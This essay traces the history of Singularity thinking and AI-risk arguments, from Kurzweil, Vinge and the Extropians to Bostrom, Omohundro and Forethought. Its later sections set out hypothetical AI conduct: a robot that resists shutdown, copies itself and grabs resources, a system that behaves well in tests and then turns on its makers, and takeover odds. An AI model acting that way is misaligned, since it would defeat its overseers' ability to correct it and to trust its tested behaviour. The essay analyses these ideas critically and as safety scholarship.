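Kurzweil expected people to become vastly smarter by merging with their technology, rather than be replaced by superhuman intelligence. He agreed that progress would "literally get out of our control", at least for people who remained as they are, but he thought civilisation would stay human even though most of its intelligence would no longer be biological. The superhuman minds would look like "transcendent servants" to people who chose not to change, and would need only a trivial part of their power to serve them. Vinge had listed nearly the same arrangement among his most extravagant hopes, while Kurzweil called it the likely outcome.

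Kurzweil's dates have hardly moved. He told Science Friday that in 1999 he had predicted that a computer would be able to do anything a human can by 2029. PC Gamer reports that his 2005 book kept that date and put the merger of humans with AI around 2045. He repeated both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). According to Publishers Weekly's review of that book, he expects interfaces between brains and computers to extend the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, with virtual neurons in the cloud. He has been less consistent about how much intelligence will increase. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical chapter on a University of Southern California site, quotes him predicting a billionfold increase by 2045, while the summary of the 2024 book for the Next Big Idea Club gives a millionfold.

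Progress on merging human brains with AI is well behind progress on AI itself. According to *Aseguran que la fusión entre el cerebro humano y la inteligencia artificial*, a report by the Argentine news channel C5N, researchers in 2026 enabled people with paralysis to control a digital avatar's speech and gestures. Existing implants help patients but do not make healthy people more intelligent. No device circulates in the brain to raise intelligence, and in the scenario, nanorobots that link neurons to computers now arrive in the 2040s and 2050s.

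Kurzweil has also described merging more loosely. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he says that putting language into a machine is already "a way of us expanding who we are". On that description the merger needs no implant, but it is hard to say what would count against the prediction. The magazine notes that he advises Subsense, a company that works on brain–computer interfaces. It also includes an objection from the philosopher Susan Schneider, who warns that someone who is enhanced enough may no longer be the same person. Vinge had the same worry about a mind that lives forever.

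### Yudkowsky's three schools

In a 2007 post for the institute's blog, Yudkowsky complained that people were mashing different ideas into "Singularity paste". He separated three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one:

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change | Change follows smooth curves, so people can date future inventions fairly precisely | Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
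| Event horizon | Minds smarter than humans will make the future different in kind | Nobody less intelligent can predict anything about that future | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds that can improve minds close a loop of positive feedback | Each improvement sets off more than one other of similar size, until superintelligence | Good, Yudkowsky |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Extending Moore's Law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the event horizon claim because it predicts what superhuman minds will achieve. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion claim, because progress should no longer follow the old curve once those minds are doing the research.

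Kurzweil's predictions illustrate the conflict. He expects AI to reach human level by 2029 and immediately soar past it, yet he puts the Singularity in 2045. That sixteen-year gap is very hard to explain if the strong explosion claim is right. He also predicts that civilisation will stay human, which he cannot know if the strong event-horizon claim is right. Kurzweil openly rejects the event-horizon claim, saying that people can reason abstractly about what lies beyond the Singularity.

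Vinge only loosely fits his own school, the event horizon. He based his date for the Singularity on a hardware trend and took its mechanism from Good, and he described the minds that would follow it in some detail, including their ability to copy and merge parts of themselves. He seems to have accepted the school's core claim but not its strong one.

### Has the Singularity begun?

The thirty years in Vinge's abstract ended in 2023, though his wider window runs until 2030. He died in 2024, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor*. He had predicted that the idea would become commonplace, and by 2026 it had. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the founders of the payments company Stripe told investors the world had entered the Singularity on 1 January. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic also say it has begun, while Demis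 Hassabis of Google DeepMind places humanity in its "foothills".

Much of this is a claim that change is accelerating. Stripe's evidence is that sign-ups rose 50 per cent in a year and the number of companies founded through its incorporation service more than doubled. Clark means that science is moving faster than people can easily follow. Both claims are closer to von Neumann's remark than to Vinge's Singularity, which required superhuman minds.

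Musk went further in November, after the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpoge announced that he had used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived' as Meta AI chief warns* quotes his post: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, reported that the proof had not yet been checked. Four days later, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) described it as machine-verified, but noted that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. Alpoge says he guided Claude through the proof, so the episode looks more like Vinge's intelligence amplification than like a machine working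 alone.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun mocked Musk's claim. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes him asking how superintelligence could have arrived when there is no fully autonomous driving, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, and no robot that can match an untrained eight-year-old. This is a good objection if superintelligence means outdoing people at everything, as Good's ultraintelligent machine would. It counts against Vinge's Singularity only if a mind needs those skills to speed up research and create its successors.

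## How did AI optimists and AI worriers come out of the same circles?

Several of the people who later disagreed most sharply about advanced AI had argued with one another on the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s. The Extropians were a mostly American group who wanted to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of the human mind. Vinge's Singularity interested them because it might do all of this at once.

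### The Extropians

Max More, a philosopher from Bristol, and his friend T. O. Morrow published the first issue of the journal *Extropy* in 1988. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who knew some of the Extropians, writes in *The Extropian Creed* (2000) that the first print run was 50 copies and that the magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997. The Extropy Institute followed in 1990 and its mailing list in 1991, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*. The Observer (1995) described the Extropians as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians, and found some of them crammed into a flat in Culver City, California.

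The Extropians took their name from extropy, meant as the opposite of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. More (1996), in *The Extropian Principles*, defines extropy as a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity and growth, though he gives no way of measuring it. His five principles are boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order, the idea that markets and other unplanned systems coordinate people better than any central authority can. More wanted people to live without a fixed limit, move their personalities into better bodies and eventually merge with their machines. He dismissed environmentalists' forecasts of doom and expected that, under the price system, people would find substitutes for anything that ran short.

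When More posted the principles to the list in July 1996, the economist Robin Hanson asked how far the members shared them. More replied in *Re: The Extropian Principles* (1996) that he would like to know more about that himself. Goertzel thought the vast majority were radical libertarians who wanted little or no government, and that this mixture of politics and technology made the movement unusual.

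Belief in the Singularity was optional. More wrote that accelerating progress was leading to one "in the eyes of some of us". His principles also contrast dynamic optimism with passive faith that God, the state or extraterrestrials will solve one's problems. Hoping that a superintelligence will solve them could easily count as passive faith too. More did favour "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but in the same sentence he promised not to stifle progress or cringe before the unfamiliar.

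Some Extropians had already faced the possibility that people would not survive the future they were working for. Goertzel quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, a hero of the movement, who told the writer Mark Dery in 1993 that the social effects of robots hardly mattered because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Goertzel conceded that Moravec was playing devil's advocate, but he saw a contradiction between this detachment and More's picture of a benevolent superior being. He called that contradiction the movement's core weakness and a main source of its energy.

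### The 1998 argument about Vinge

In September 1998 members of the list discussed Vinge for two weeks. The fifteen selected posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) deal mostly with how fast change would come and whether people could understand the world that followed, and they hardly mention danger.

The programmer Hal Finney challenged the claim that humans could no more understand posthuman minds than insects can understand people. He pointed out that insects predict people quite well for their own purposes. A butterfly avoids large animals, including humans, and lice and ants have thrived by living near us. People might likewise predict the simple parts of posthuman behaviour without understanding the thoughts behind it.

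Hanson wanted the group to examine one definite claim, Vinge's, instead of a dozen private versions of the Singularity. He read Vinge as saying that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking. He objected that economic growth had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years although human brains ran no faster, and that computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without much effect on growth. Finney replied that there might still be too little computing power to matter, and that once machines did most of the world's thinking, the world's ability to solve problems could grow as fast as the machines improved. Hanson answered that even this implied a doubling perhaps every two years, which might not be fast enough to fit Vinge's claim.

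Vinge took part through messages that Hanson forwarded. He reduced his 1993 position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was plausible and that the progress it brought would be harder to understand. He also ranked the possible outcomes, though he called it foolish to bet on them. He thought the most likely was a very hard takeoff from networks of many small, interacting processes. The second most likely was that there would be no Singularity, because people would never learn to manage complex software. The slow amplification of human intelligence and a gentle merger of people and machines into one larger organism tied for third.

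Hanson gave up, complaining that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge would not defend his opinions about timing and speed. The complaint is fair as far as these posts go, since Vinge gave few reasons for his ranking. But the two outcomes he ranked highest were opposites, so at least he did not think the matter was settled.

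Hanson then turned to the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth, made by Yudkowsky, then nineteen. Yudkowsky supposed that computers double in speed every two years while humans design them. Once computers as capable as people take over the design work, each doubling halves the time needed for the next, because the computers think twice as fast. Infinitely many doublings then fit into four years.

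This assumes that ideas do not get harder to find, which means setting β to zero in the growth model that researchers now apply to AI software. Hanson's reply made the same criticism in effect. He pointed out that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in doubling times. He also doubted that doubling times had shortened in proportion to the growth in the number of hardware researchers, though he asked whether anyone had figures. He did not expect that doubling the number of researchers next year would halve the time to the next doubling. Later estimates of r are attempts to supply the figures he asked for.

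Yudkowsky conceded that he had meant the scenario to illustrate positive feedback and that it was not a plausible forecast. It left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thought, all of which he thought would speed things up. Given computing power equal to a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he thought he could produce an AI of superhuman scientific ability within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. He wrote that he believed in the Singularity "Because I, personally, think I can do it," a statement of confidence that Hanson had no way to test.

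Damien Sullivan, another member, thought the Singularity had largely happened. No single person understands the whole of a Boeing 747, but companies can build them because language, money, writing and law let people combine their thinking. Engineers were also already using each generation of chips to design the next. This had produced steady exponential growth, and he saw no reason for it to become explosive. Chollet made a similar argument about civilisation nineteen years later.

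Yudkowsky ended his contribution to the quarrel with a parody of the King James Bible, in which the Singularity appears to a mathematician, a nanotechnologist, an economist and himself, and "each man saw it as if he himself had invented it". This describes the list well, because its members shared a premise but didn't agree on how to work out what followed from it.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

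Yudkowsky came to the Singularity through a library copy of Vinge's stories. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled reading Vinge's sentence about the point where "extrapolation breaks down" and thinking first that Vinge was right, then that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later he put the essay *Staring Into the Singularity* online. In November 1996, when he was seventeen, he posted an announcement, in *Sites* (Yudkowsky 1996), that included an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

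At first he was sure that superhuman minds would be ethical and that he would therefore survive and become one of them. By September 1998 he was still sure they would be ethical, but no longer that he would survive, because simple efficiency might require them to take people apart for their atoms. He accepted this, arguing that every earlier generation had died and that humanity was certain to die within a billion years, so it would not be so horrible if it died giving birth to something greater. He wrote that his dedication to the Singularity hardly changed as the probabilities of such outcomes varied between 0 and 90 per cent.

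He later set out the reasoning behind this confidence in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, where he calls his younger self "Eliezer1997". Eliezer1997 reasoned roughly that life either has a meaning or doesn't. If it doesn't, every outcome is worth zero, so the possibility can be ignored when making decisions. If it does, people have failed for 2,500 years to discover it, so they need a superintelligence to find out. Building one is therefore the right thing to do if anything is. Someone who objects that it would exterminate humanity must be saying either that extermination is right or that nothing is.

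The older Yudkowsky finds more mistakes in this argument than he can count, and two matter most. First, the cancelling trick works for any constant, such as a value of 100 for every outcome, so the argument has nothing to do with meaning. Second, the argument assumes that any mind that worked out what is right would necessarily do it. If the orthogonality thesis is right, that assumption fails and the objection about extermination stands.

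He also wanted to hurry for a practical reason, because he feared that people would build nanotechnological weapons before they built a superintelligence to protect them. Every delay therefore seemed to put the survival of intelligent life at risk. AI developers who worry about their rivals still make similar arguments.

Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) proposed an institution to bring about the Singularity, and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence followed in July 2000. Goertzel traces the institute to discussions on Yudkowsky's "Singularitarian" mailing list. The founders intended to cause Good's intelligence explosion by building a "seed AI", a moderately intelligent program that would start the loop of self-improvement by rewriting its own code. According to Yudkowsky's note on the plan, within months of the founding he thought much of the document was obsolete,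 including its scheme for starting a whole AI industry.

In the same year Yudkowsky began to work on how to give an AI a morality. He did not yet think that the outcome depended on it, but the work made him think about AI motives in technical terms for the first time. The resulting paper, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), separates the question of whether a new mind would help or harm the world from the question of how to build one, and describes the design that a benevolent, or "Friendly", AI would need. The institute still meant to build a self-improving machine, but it now thought that a good outcome depended on a particular design.

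The last step came in late 2002, when, by his account in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) looked back at his 1997 proposals and saw what they would have done if anyone had carried them out. He had known about the problem of Friendly AI for some time but had kept going, partly because AI researchers lose status when they admit they are not ready to write code. He now concluded that good reasons for taking a risk do not reduce it: "Nature was allowed to kill me." The only safe rule would have been to refuse to proceed until he knew that doing so was safe.

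In the 1998 post, he had calmly accepted the death of everyone he loved because he thought they would be dying for a Singularity that could not go wrong. He assumed that anything that intelligent would be too smart to be corrupted. By the end of 2002, he saw that humanity could die and leave nothing of value behind.

Yudkowsky's story depends heavily on memory. He wrote it years afterwards, and in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he says that he distrusts his reconstruction and finds his old writings too painful to reread. The posts from 1996 and 1998 support his main point, though, and are if anything more extreme than his summary. No experiment or new fact about computers contributed to his change of mind. He still believed in the intelligence explosion, but he came to doubt that intelligence brings goodness and that a best guess is good enough to act on. On his website, he now describes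 everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier as completely obsolete.

In the comments on the 2008 post, the AI researcher Shane Legg objected that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also thought that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so the careful project would not finish first. Another commenter replied that there is no point in finishing sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome. Legg's first objection is stronger because it holds even if nobody is racing.

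Another commenter asked whether Yudkowsky had gone back and considered routes other than AI, and quoted him as saying in December 2002 that he would like to see research organisations work on enhancing human intelligence, and that he had ideas to offer if someone would pay at least a hundred million dollars a year. Nobody provided the money, and computers kept improving, so the institute stayed with AI. Vinge had also preferred enhancing human intelligence in 1993.

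### SL4 and the Singularity Summits

Yudkowsky started another mailing list, SL4, in 2000. The name stands for Shock Level 4, the top of a scale he had devised to rank people by how much future technology they can contemplate without alarm. People at level 1 are comfortable with virtual reality, and people at level 4 with the Singularity. He meant the list for people already convinced that the Singularity was possible, so they could argue about how to design a self-improving AI and keep it friendly. Goertzel posted there, as did Michael Anissimov, who later handled the institute's publicity.

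The institute took the subject to a wider audience with the Singularity Summit, first held at Stanford University in May 2006. The investor Peter Thiel backed it, and Kurzweil was the best-known speaker. Bostrom, More and Yudkowsky, who had all taken part in the Extropian discussions, also spoke, as did critics such as the environmentalist Bill McKibben. The Summit became annual and ran until 2012.

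The physicist and computer scientist Steve Omohundro spoke at the second Singularity Summit, in San Francisco in September 2007. His talk, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro 2007), began with Good's paragraph about the ultraintelligent machine, which Yudkowsky had already quoted at the same event. Omohundro argued that almost any self-improving system would try to preserve itself and acquire resources, whatever its goals. His own company, Self-Aware Systems, was trying to build such a system, and he noted that other groups doing the same were in the room. He didn't know when the technology would arrive, but he thought that even a slight chance of its coming within Kurzweil's ten to forty years made it essential to understand it first.

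### Who went where

Legg and Demis Hassabis both spoke at the 2010 Summit. That year they founded the AI company DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman to build the kind of AI they had been discussing, and Thiel became one of its first investors. The worriers' conference is therefore directly linked to one of the leading AI laboratories, though DeepMind might have found money elsewhere. Legg has said for years that AI could be extremely dangerous, so he doesn't fit neatly on either side.

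Goertzel stayed an optimist. He was close to the Extropians, but in 2000 he was already criticising their politics because he thought they paid suspiciously little attention to how wealth from new technology would reach the poor. He worked with the Singularity Institute for a time, but he never accepted that building an advanced AI without a proof of friendliness would almost certainly end in disaster.

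Hanson kept the doubts he had in 1998. He and Yudkowsky debated hard takeoff at length on a blog in 2008 and again in person in 2011, and Yudkowsky, Hanson and Sotala collected these exchanges in a book. Bostrom, who had offered the list his own scenario based on nanotechnology and the copying of human minds into computers, became the best-known academic writer on the danger. The Extropy Institute closed in 2006. Its board said its mission was "essentially completed", according to doc.surf, which reproduces an encyclopedia article on the movement.

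Anissimov moved furthest from the others politically. After leaving the institute, he wrote in support of neoreaction, a right-wing movement that rejects democracy. The accelerationist Land was already one of its leading authors.

### Land's circle at Warwick

Land came from academic philosophy, not from the Extropians or computer science. He taught at the University of Warwick, in a department known for its work on French and German thinkers. *Renegade Academia* (Reynolds, 2009) quotes a cryptic history by the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, the group around Land and the cultural theorist Sadie Plant. The history dates the group to October 1995 and lists Land among its ingredients as a "malfunctioning academic".

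Before that, Warwick postgraduates had been running a conference called Virtual Futures. *Charles J. Stivale's Synopsis of VF 1994* lists Land's talk "Meltdown" in the programme for 8 May 1994. The theme in 1995 was the philosophy of Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, whose main work together was *Capitalism and Schizophrenia*. The speakers that year included a performance artist with a mechanical third arm. Internet and Comms Today's *Virtual Futures '95* (1995) reports that Land spoke in the dark over techno music and that almost nobody could hear him.

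The earliest documented contact between the two milieus took place at that conference, held from 25 to 28 May 1995, though earlier contacts may have gone unrecorded. Durham (1995), in *Cyber seers*, a report for Times Higher Education, names Alexander Chislenko, a Russian émigré and member of the Extropians, among the optimists there, and also quotes Land. Durham does not describe any conversation between the two men, and the conference was large enough that they may not have met. Durham counted 540 people, the magazine reported "well over 300", and one of the organisers recalled on the Virtual Futures website in 2007 that nearly a thousand were in the main hall on the Saturday evening.

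Goertzel recalls that his close friend Chislenko envisioned a "hypereconomy" in which artificial agents pay one another for goods and advice, and buy options on lettuce for their owners. This resembles Land's picture of capitalism as a process that produces intelligence. Both circles were also interested in order that arises without a planner. More's reading list included a book by the chemist Ilya Prigogine on self-organisation, and a talk at Warwick by the writer Manuel DeLanda reminded Durham of Prigogine.

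But they wanted opposite things from it. In his principles, More wanted the individual to become more intelligent, live longer and take responsibility for the result. Land looked forward to the collapse of the boundaries of the self, and told the magazine that the interesting processes would begin "when we don't know where we begin or where we stop".

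## Why do AI-risk writers treat the explosion as a danger?

Good's argument ends with machines far more intelligent than people but leaves open what those machines would do, so a reader could accept every step and still expect a golden age. AI-risk writers see the explosion as a danger because they add four claims: intelligence does not guarantee good goals; almost any goal gives a machine reasons to protect itself and gather resources; people cannot yet state their values precisely enough for a machine to follow them safely; and a fast explosion leaves no time to correct mistakes.

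### The orthogonality thesis

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the claim about goals its standard form, the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom treats intelligence and final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, as independent, so that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". On this view, a superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating the digits of pi.

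Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that falls on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought such a man irrational, but Bostrom's argument requires only that the man could plan brilliantly around his odd preference. Bostrom argues similarly that even if moral facts exist, and anyone who fully grasped them would act on them, a machine could be a superb planner without being able to grasp them.

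*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review in Reason of a later book, objects that the book builds its conclusion into its definition of intelligence. The objection has some force against Bostrom too, since a definition that leaves out values makes it easy to conclude that values can vary. But the danger doesn't depend on the definition, because a machine that can out-plan every human being is just as powerful whether or not we call it intelligent.

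Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis is only about logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might be hard in practice. He allows exceptions even to this claim of possibility, because a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. So the thesis can't show that bad goals are likely. It removes one reason for comfort, the young Yudkowsky's assumption that superhuman minds would be ethical. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom's defence of the thesis in his 2014 book also appeals to the possibility of stable, overwhelming final goals. Land denies that a self-improving mind could have such goals.

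### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2008) thought that even a machine with a pointless goal would be dangerous. In *The Basic AI Drives*, he describes tendencies that he expects in sufficiently advanced AI of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". He claims that without special precautions, a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

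Omohundro (2009) argues in *AGI-08 Talk* that a system with a goal looks for actions that make achieving the goal more likely. Improving its own software is an especially good way to do this, because the improvement keeps helping it afterwards. But a change that subtly altered the goal would also last, and would be a disaster by the system's present standards. The system therefore has reason to study itself and work out exactly what its goal is before it changes anything.

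Omohundro expected a self-improving system to end up with a utility function, a rule that scores each possible outcome by how desirable it is. He relied on a theorem in economics that an agent whose choices don't fit some utility function can lose resources for nothing. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles until their money ran out. Evolution and markets remove only the irrational habits that a rival is already exploiting, but a self-improving system could look for all of them in advance.

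The system uses this function to judge every proposed change, including changes to the function itself. In an example from Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a chess-playing robot would resist anyone who tried to make it value draughts as well, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro compared this with a person deciding whether to try crack cocaine, who might be blissful as an addict but refuses because they judge that life by their present values.

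The same reasoning gives the robot a motive to survive, although nobody built one in, because it can't win games once it is switched off. The robot also has a motive to acquire space, time, matter and energy, which help with almost any goal. Omohundro saw little point in forbidding self-improvement, because a capable system would treat the ban as a problem to solve. If its designers made it feel sick at the thought of changing its own code, it might build another program to do the work.

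He did allow exceptions. A system might delete part of a large utility function that it never expected to need. It might adopt a taste for revenge, and show that it had, to deter attackers. A system that became very poor might accept payment for adding a marketer's products to its goals.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, says that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble with the argument, though audience members at older lectures objected angrily. *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the moves its programmers defined, so no amount of computing power would lead it to look for ways of winning outside the game. This is true of ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro's robot already acts in the world and can predict what happens if someone pulls the plug. The objection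 therefore limits the argument to machines that plan over the real world, which are the ones that worry him.

Bostrom pointed out that the prediction that advanced AI will become perfectly rational is too strong. The theorem shows that an inconsistent agent could lose to a clever bookmaker, but an agent that expects to meet no bookmakers, or that refuses all bets, loses little by staying inconsistent and avoids the effort of becoming consistent. The argument that AI will protect its goals still holds, because it assumes only that a system compares futures by its current goals.

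Bostrom also disliked the word "drive", because people can have good reason to do something, such as file a tax return, without feeling an urge to do it. In his own version, the *instrumental convergence thesis*, some intermediate aims would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Even an AI with a modest goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, could go on acquiring resources to keep checking that it had made 32, provided this didn't require giving up anything it valued more.

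These arguments are about ideal agents and drew little on experiments. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares call them intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", although both worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had co-founded under an earlier name.

### Stating what people want

If a system will defend whatever goal it starts with, its designers need to get that goal right at the start. In a talk in November 2007, Omohundro called the utility function "the only lever" people have over the long-term behaviour of a system that can change everything else about itself.

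Designers can easily give a machine the wrong goal. If a chess robot keeps a count of its wins and its designers tell it to make that number as large as possible, it can stop playing and simply raise the number. Omohundro proposed stating the goal in terms of what should happen in the world.

That isn't enough either. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the 2014 book, an AI has the goal "make the project's sponsor happy". At first it gives helpful answers and earns money. Later it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably. It may know that the sponsor would be horrified, but by the orthogonality thesis, knowing what people meant does not make a machine adopt it as a goal.

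Each case suggests a patch, and nobody knows how many patches a complete goal would need. Omohundro thought designers would have to build in respect for property, or the system would treat fraud and bank robbery as great ways to get resources. He also admitted that many AI systems had no explicit utility function, which worried him more because he expected advanced systems to choose one on their own.

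### What does speed add?

Omohundro also thought other AIs could police a badly behaved one, much as society keeps most human psychopaths in order with punishments that reliably outweigh what they hope to gain. This works only while the other AIs are stronger than the one they are policing, and a fast explosion could reverse that.

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "Basic AI Drives" and Catastrophic Risks*, argues that an AI that might beat humanity has more reason to cooperate if it can't be confident of winning. Suppose cooperation would give it a fifth of what it could get by taking over, and a failed attempt would leave it with nothing. Attacking is the better choice only if its chance of success is above one in five. If a single system gets far ahead of every rival, its chance of success approaches certainty and this reason to cooperate disappears.

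A fast explosion also leaves little time to correct errors. In the simple growth model with r at 1.2 and a first doubling of one month, the tenth doubling takes about nine days. If a laboratory began a month of safety tests at the start of that doubling, the software's efficiency would double four times before the tests ended, and the results would apply to a version one-sixteenth as efficient as the current one. At r = 0.8, the tests would finish well before the tenth doubling did. Both calculations assume that development continues during the tests.

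People may have little chance to practise before an intelligence explosion. In an essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky compares a weak AI that has access to its own code with a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain, since neither would get anywhere. On this view, self-improvement does almost nothing until a system is good enough at it, and then does a great deal, so experience with weak systems would teach people little about strong ones.

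Much of the case for danger does not depend on an intelligence explosion. The orthogonality thesis, the motives for self-protection and the difficulty of stating goals would hold even if machines took a century to overtake people. Bostrom's best-known warning, the *treacherous turn*, is set in a world where AI improves over decades. Self-driving vehicles have fewer accidents as they become smarter, and the public concludes that smarter AI is safer. A more general system then behaves well in every test, because cooperation serves its goals while it is weak. Once it is strong enough to win, it strikes without warning. It might even malfunction in some reassuring way and let its makers shut it down, if it expected them to trust a successor with similar goals.

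Slow progress would give people more systems to study before this point, but also a longer record of good behaviour that could mislead them. The idea that a system might behave well only until it can win is hard to test, because good behaviour in tests can't count against it. To check it, researchers would have to find out what a system is aiming at, or put it in situations where it believes it can win.

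### Bostrom in 2014, Yudkowsky and Soares in 2025

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* combines these premises. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, gives the book's central thesis as the claim that an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility and that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of one. Besides orthogonality and instrumental convergence, the argument needs the premise that the first superintelligence could gain control of any resource on Earth, including people. The explosion makes this premise easier to believe.

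Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, dropped both hedges in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They claim, in a passage quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, that if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI, everybody on Earth will die. Speed is not part of the condition, so it would also apply to a superintelligence that human engineers had built slowly and by hand. MIRI's *The Problem*, a separate introduction from the same year, likewise starts from the leading AI companies' aim of building AI that can do anything a human can.

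Certainty about disaster is harder to justify. The orthogonality thesis shows that a bad goal is possible, and instrumental convergence shows that many goals would make a powerful system dangerous. To conclude that "everyone dies", Yudkowsky and Soares also have to show that current methods will almost certainly produce such a goal and that nobody could contain the resulting system. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that by April 2022 Yudkowsky was already writing that humanity wasn't going to solve the problem of aligning AI with human interests, "or even try very hard". The bluntness is partly a choice. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes a dispute among people worried about AI, some of whom think moderation keeps government and industry listening, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful messages.

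### The benefits they expect

The same writers expect enormous benefits if the goals are right. In his 2007 talk, Omohundro said he thought AI and nanotechnology could cure every disease and, given the right social structure, eliminate poverty. He mentioned proposals to reverse global warming and noted that many in the audience wanted to eliminate death. Bostrom says deliberate effort might produce a superintelligence that values human welfare or moral goodness, though he thinks one that values only the digits of pi is probably easier to build. Even Yudkowsky and Soares write that "the situation is not hopeless".

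Kurzweil would recognise most of this future, and he agrees with the AI-risk writers about the size of the intelligence explosion. But he expects its benefits to arrive as technology continues on its course, while the AI-risk writers expect them only if somebody works out how to give the machines the right goals before they become too strong to correct.

### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, considers what would happen if AI compressed a century of technical progress into ten years. It rejects the view, shared by many AI-risk writers, that alignment decides everything because misaligned AI would disempower humanity and aligned AI would solve the remaining problems.

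Technology can speed up without human thought or elections speeding up with it. Forethought researchers illustrate this by imagining the last hundred years at ten times the speed. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. People would have as little time to respond as if technology had advanced at its normal pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

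The estimate behind this compares two growth rates. The number of AI systems that developers can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because the computing power for running models grows 2.5-fold and the efficiency of running them grows tenfold. Human research effort grows about 4 per cent a year. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would therefore grow far faster than before. The researchers think a century of progress in a decade needs roughly a 600-fold rise in effort, which they raise to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment.

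Their conservative scenario assumes that training runs have stopped growing and that there is no software feedback loop. Effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten millionfold over the decade, though they later give ten billionfold for what looks like the same case. A century of progress in a decade therefore doesn't depend on Good's explosion, to which they give roughly even odds. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord also allows that self-improvement may only multiply the speed of progress, or may fizzle.

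The weak point is the step from thinking to technology. The tenfold allowance for experiments and equipment is a guess, and it assumes that more thinking can always make up for fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu's second estimate for AI laboratories suggested it might not. If it can't, a ten-millionfold rise in thinking could still leave researchers waiting for the same drug trials and test rigs.

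The Forethought researchers reply that progress is an average across fields, so a century's worth could come from mathematics, computer science and simulation even if medicine did not advance. If so, the figure holds, but the warning is weaker, because many of the dangers they list are physical: engineered plagues, larger nuclear arsenals, machines that build with single atoms, and insect-sized drones, so small that one for every person alive would fit in a large aircraft hangar. All of these need laboratories or factories, so a century of mathematics in ten years would bring fewer of them.

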